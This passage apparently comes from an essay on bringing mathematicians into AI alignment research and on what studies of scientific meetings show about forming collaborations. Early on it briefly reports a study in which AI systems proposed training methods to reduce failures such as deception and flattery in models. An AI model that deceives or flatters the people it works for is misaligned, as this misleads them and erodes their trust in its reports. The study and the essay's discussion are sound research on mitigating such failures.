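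Gillen also isn't sure how much AI will speed up his team's work, and he thinks most safety research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He thinks delaying the race towards it is generally more important. Before joining, he worried that research on automation could make AI more capable. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but he says that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything else it does.

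The evidence for automation is better where researchers can already measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' other abilities. Public benchmarks already existed for these failures, but Resolution's hardest questions don't have benchmarks, and deciding what to measure is a large part of the research.

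### What mathematicians can do when AI proves the theorems

Many alignment meetings have offered mathematicians problems to solve. The AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 suggests that this is now a weaker reason to recruit them. Organisers who want a proof of a precise conjecture may do better to give it to an AI than to invite a mathematician.

But Aaronson and Ambainis had already written an exact statement, and alignment has few of those. Even the no-coincidence conjecture took the Alignment Research Center three attempts to state. The founders of Resolution write that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", and that AI does not yet have as much of this judgment as the best human researchers. They wrote this before that autumn's results, but proving an old conjecture is not evidence that AI can pose a good new one.

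Shafi Goldwasser is trying something similar with the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which she founded with the cryptographers Yael Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan to find exact definitions of safety and designs that satisfy them. The founders point out that definitions and constructions develop together in cryptography. A new method can reveal the right concept, and an impossibility proof can show that the question was badly posed.

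This makes it harder to leave definitions to people and proofs to machines. Mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong while trying to prove something with it, so they could learn less about their definitions if AI does all the proofs. But they could also try many more definitions. A theorist might propose one in the morning and learn by the afternoon that a useless system satisfies it. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger, and nobody seems to have studied this for alignment.

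A computer can verify each step of a formal proof more reliably than a person can, but it can't tell whether the theorem addresses the original concern. Levine's imagined tool for proving inequalities can fail in this way. Someone who understands both the mathematics and the concern still has to check that the two match. This check takes fewer people than proving theorems does, and they need to know a good deal about alignment.

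Mathematicians may also soon have little to add. Resolution wants to record how experts choose between research directions, so that AI can learn to choose better. If that works, the people it hires for their judgment will have helped make that judgment less scarce. Its founders think AI will eventually acquire this skill, so their case for recruiting theorists is strongest for the next few years.

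For now, the strongest argument is for recruiting people who are good at posing questions, and this changes whom organisers should invite. Neat puzzles attract people who like solving them, and those people may lose interest if an AI gets there first. Progress in AI could also bring people into alignment, as it did Murfet, who moved to the field partly because he expected machines to take over pure mathematics.

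Newcomers may have fewer places to learn this kind of judgment. Resolution's founders say researchers acquire it through long experience and intensive mentorship, but they don't currently plan to provide that mentorship. They acknowledge that recruiting senior researchers could reduce opportunities for younger ones, and have asked for ideas about postdoctoral posts elsewhere. Gillen's team does plan to take interns and junior researchers later. Timaeus had far less money but hired research assistants in its first month. One of them, George Wang, became a joint first author of both its 2024 papers on small language models.

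## What studies of scientific meetings show about format

Timaeus might have formed without the 2023 summit, and we can't tell from its history how likely that was. A controlled evaluation could estimate a meeting's effect on its guests as a group, but there is no widely known evaluation of this kind for any alignment meeting. Researchers have studied meetings in medicine, political science and the natural sciences more rigorously. They found that meetings create a small number of new collaborations, and that people whose research was already close tended to gain the most. This is discouraging for anyone who wants mathematicians to work with alignment researchers.

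### Random rooms at Harvard

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested whether putting researchers in a room together makes them more likely to collaborate. Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance scans. To apply, a team needed at least one member who had attended one of three evening events. Each night, the experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of four rooms of 28 to 43 people, for a total of 402 participants across the three events.

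Each participant's poster answered three questions: what they wanted to find out, why it mattered, and what they needed to succeed. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details from the three nights. People in different rooms could therefore read about each other's ideas, but they had much less chance to discuss them.

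Applications were due about five weeks later. Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room applied for a grant together, 75% more than the 0.16% of those in different rooms. That was 19 same-room pairs, compared with about 11 if the room had made no difference. Boudreau and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%, but their main estimates are significant only at the 10% level, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

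The paper's averages imply that the whole gain came from pairs in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology.

| Pairs | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

Sharing a room seems to have made no difference for researchers from different clinical areas, such as a neurologist and an oncologist. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that common ground may help people turn a conversation into a project, or that changing clinical area may take too much effort. The table's top row contains only 20 successful pairs, so another experiment could easily produce different percentages.

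Differences in skill were less of an obstacle. The grant program needed imaging experts to work with clinicians who understood the medical problems, and the two can use different skills on the same disease. Among pairs with one of each, sharing a room raised the rate from about 0.16% to 0.27%. This is close to the overall increase, though it again comes from very few pairs.

The best predictor of a joint application was having written a paper together before, which raised a pair's chance by about 12 percentage points, roughly 100 times as much as sharing a room did.

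### What a 75% increase amounts to

A 75% increase sounds large, but the starting rate was tiny. The number of extra joint applications per hundred pairs was

> 100 × (0.0028 − 0.0016) = 0.12

or about one for every 830 pairs that shared a room.

If an alignment workshop with 100 guests ran one session like Harvard's, split across three rooms, 1,617 of the 4,950 possible pairs of guests would share a room. At Harvard's rates, between two and three of those 1,617 pairs would have applied together anyway, and the session would add about two more (0.1 to 2.9, using the reported confidence interval).

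Two extra projects are well worth 90 minutes when the guests have already travelled to the workshop, but they wouldn't justify the whole workshop if nothing else came of it. The experiment measures only the effect of arranging who meets whom. It doesn't measure what the whole event achieved, because the pairs in different rooms attended too.

### Six years later

A grant application five weeks after an event doesn't show whether a collaboration will last. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the Harvard participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. They also used data from electronic badges that recorded who stood face to face during the event. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs.

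On average, pairs who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than other pairs. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest gain, but it narrowly rules out a lasting 75% increase.

The paper's summary gives a more optimistic result, that scientists who interacted wrote 1.2 more papers together if they had some interests in common. Here, having some interests in common means that their clinical areas partly overlapped, which was possible only when someone's proposal covered two areas. Only about 300 pairs (1.9%) qualified, and the confidence interval runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more. The estimate is also for pairs who talked, and judging by the published correlations, only about one in six pairs in the same room spent even a minute face to face. Being assigned to the same room added only about 0.2 papers for partly overlapping pairs.

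Talking led to about one fewer paper over the six years among pairs in the same clinical area, even though these pairs had gained the most in the short run. The reason is unclear and may be chance. Pairs in the same area who applied for a grant together later published more than other pairs, but they may have been better matched to begin with.

The follow-up shows that counting proposals soon after a meeting can mislead organisers about its lasting effect. If the Harvard researchers had stopped in March 2012, they would have reported a striking success and had no reason to doubt that it would last.

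### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) measures the effect of a whole conference by studying one that was cancelled because of a hurricane. The American Political Science Association called off its 2012 meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start. The program, already public, listed who would have been there.

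Campos and colleagues compared the 2012 meeting with the association's previous three, and checked whether the same change occurred at a similar political science conference that took place as usual each year. If political scientists had become less inclined to work together, collaboration should have fallen among participants in both conferences. The researchers excluded working papers from the first year and journal articles from roughly the first two, because that work had probably begun before the conference. They also excluded pairs who were already presenting a paper together.

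The meeting's cancellation reduced the share of participants who later coauthored with someone else on the program by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The loss was clear only for collaborations between people at different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet than colleagues in the same department.

This effect is minuscule per pair, since a simple comparison suggests that the cancellation prevented 76 collaborations among 8.8 million possible pairs, or fewer than one per 100,000. The effect per person is fairly similar to Harvard's. The eight extra pairs at Harvard involved at most 16 of the 402 participants, or 4%, compared with 2.4% at the political science meeting. The larger conference may have done better, because a joint paper years later is much harder to achieve than a joint application. Comparing formats by collaborations per pair makes small events look far superior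 because so many pairs at a large event never meet.

Shared interests mattered here as well. The share of participants who later wrote with someone from the same broad theme of the conference fell by about half, though the estimate was smaller and no longer significant when Campos and colleagues included only people who were almost certain to have attended. Unlike the Harvard study, theirs found no sign that being in the same session helped, probably because people in a conference session mostly sit and listen, while people at Harvard had to talk about their posters. If so, alignment workshops are right to arrange one-to-one meetings instead of relying on talks to bring people together.

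The cancellation had no detectable effect on the total number of papers participants published, and many seem to have found other co-authors. For political science as a whole, the conference mainly changed who worked with whom. That change was perhaps for the better, since pairs who did meet went on to publish in somewhat higher-ranked journals. This kind of substitution should trouble alignment organisers less, because they want professors to write papers on alignment instead of other subjects.

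Conferences can also spread ideas without creating new partnerships. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2016), Leon and McQuillin used the same cancellation to estimate that presenting a paper brought it 15 to 17 more downloads within two years and raised its chance of being cited by five percentage points.

These results come from one cancelled meeting in one discipline. The cancellation also stopped the job interviews normally held alongside the talks, but Campos and colleagues looked for signs that this had distorted their results and found none.

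### Small groups and repeated meetings

Small groups let participants talk in more depth than large rooms do, but fewer pairs meet. Scialog, a series of three-day conferences run by an American research funder, uses both. Each conference brings together about 50 early-career scientists and 10 senior ones. The organisers assign the younger scientists to discussions of 8 to 10 people and to small groups of 3 or 4.

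*Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) uses records from four of these conferences, with 254 participants and 4,897 pairs who could have started working together. The research team modelled mathematically how contact leads to collaboration, accounting for people's memory of one another after they talk. Zajdela and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *Dynamics of social interaction*, using methods from physics. The model matched the actual collaborations better than seven alternatives did, which supports the idea that organisers can influence who works together by choosing the groups. But an algorithm made the assignments rather than a lottery, so this is weaker causal evidence than Harvard's experiment.

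*Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) studies how teams of three form at Scialog. People who already know each other are more likely to collaborate, whatever group they are in, so the paper uses only the first conference in each series to reduce the effect of existing relationships.

Small groups bring fewer pairs of people together. If organisers divide 100 guests into groups of four, only 150 pairs meet in each round, compared with 1,617 in three large rooms. To produce as many collaborations per round, a small group would have to raise each pair's chance of collaborating by about eleven times as much as a large room does. That is possible, since most pairs in Harvard's rooms hardly spoke, but none of these studies compares the two arrangements directly.

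There is better evidence that meeting repeatedly helps. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studied scientists who served together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. It used differences in when people served to separate the effect of meeting from that of having similar interests. Scientists who had served together cited each other's work more, for up to ten years after they first met, and the effect grew with the number of times they met. Citing someone is much easier than working with them, but this suggests that getting to know a person matters, beyond knowing that they exist.

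In the Harvard follow-up, however, talking led pairs in the same clinical area to cite each other less. Lane and colleagues think competition may be the reason. Many of the Harvard participants were competing for the same grants, whereas people on a review panel judge other scientists' applications. An alignment meeting attached to a grant fund could create similar rivalry, though the Harvard grants required teams, which also gave people a reason to cooperate.

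*Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied the Gordon Research Conferences, a prestigious series in the natural sciences. According to ESSEC's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*, the research covered more than 1,200 attendees of 15 conferences. Attendees who had never worked with anyone else there became more likely to do so, and those who had were more likely to continue. Scientists choose whether to attend these conferences, so the results depend on how well the study's statistical methods correct for that choice.

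They also found that junior researchers and people with earlier ties to the conference gained more than others. This suggests that events like ILIAD, where many of the same people return each year, may help their attendees more than a workshop that invites senior professors once, since those professors are neither junior nor already connected to the event.

### Longer stays and bigger grants

None of these studies isolates the effect of a meeting's length. Harvard's sessions lasted 90 minutes and the political science conference was to last four days, but they also differed in size, subject and purpose. We therefore have no good estimate of how much more a two-week summit or a semester at a theory institute would achieve than a two-day workshop. The findings on repeated contact make it plausible that longer stays help, since people who live and work in the same place for weeks will meet many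 times.

Some research institutes specialise in residential meetings, including Oberwolfach in Germany and Banff in Canada for mathematics, Dagstuhl in Germany for computer science, and the American Institute of Mathematics, which hosted the 2011 workshop on singular learning theory. There seems to be no widely known study that compares their visitors' joint papers with those of similar researchers who did not attend. An institute that turns down good proposals for lack of space could compare the later work of the groups it accepted with that of the groups it narrowly rejected. Until one does, the case for long stays will depend mostly on stories of successful partnerships.

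The studies don't isolate the effect of money either. Everyone in the Harvard experiment could apply for the same grants, so it shows what contact may add when funding is already available. The grants gave people a reason and a deadline to find a partner, and the session might have achieved much less without them. The political science conference led to new collaborations without such grants, so money isn't essential. To find out how much it adds, a funder would have to offer grants at some meetings and not others.

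### Learning a new problem

Visitors to alignment meetings have more to do than participants in any of these events did. Everyone at Harvard had written down a medical question before they arrived, and needed only a partner or a tool to answer it. Many mathematicians come to an alignment workshop without a question about alignment, so they have to learn a problem and decide it is worth their time before they can look for a partner.

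A mathematician and an alignment researcher may therefore resemble the neurologist and the oncologist, who gained nothing measurable from sharing a room. They might have more in common than their job titles suggest; Geoffrey Irving and a complexity theorist, for example, both know the theory of interactive proofs. But at Harvard a shared problem made up for different skills, and academics who visit alignment programs more often have the relevant skills without having worked on the same problem.

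Lane and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring learning. Librarians and computer programs label medical papers with standard subject terms, so the researchers could count how many terms from one scientist's earlier papers appeared for the first time in another's later work. Among pairs who already had 3 to 11 terms in common, talking raised the share of later terms that had passed between them from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six extra terms per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has. Pairs with fewer or more terms in common showed no clear gain.

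If the same is true of alignment, visitors will learn most from a conversation when they already know some of the subject. Organisers could invite people who have that knowledge or teach it first, as the 2023 summit did with a week of lectures. This is a reasonable inference from the evidence on shared background, but none of these studies tested whether teaching can create enough of that background.

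Among pairs who published together, 21% of those who had shared a room at Harvard used journals about advanced imaging, compared with 6% of other pairs. The event may have drawn them towards its subject, which is what alignment organisers want. But few pairs published together, and those who did were not a random sample.

These studies also count pairs of collaborators, so they would miss a visitor who goes home and starts working on alignment alone. If a meeting has more suitable applicants than places, its organisers could measure that effect by filling some places by lottery and looking up the publications of everyone in the lottery two years later.

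The main difficulty would be finding enough people. Suppose 7% of those who lose the lottery later publish on alignment. If attending raised this to 10%, organisers would have to follow about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, more than any alignment meeting could provide. If attending raised it to 20%, about 105 in each group would be enough. A two-day workshop is unlikely to have such a large effect, but a month-long course might, and its organisers could pool the results of several courses.

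Testing who should meet whom would be easier to arrange, because everyone could attend. Organisers could randomly assign people to rooms, as in the Harvard study, at workshops of 200 people with six rooms each. They would need five or six workshops to have the same chance as that study of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. FAR.AI held three workshops of about that size or larger between December 2025 and July 2026, so it could finish such an experiment in about two years.
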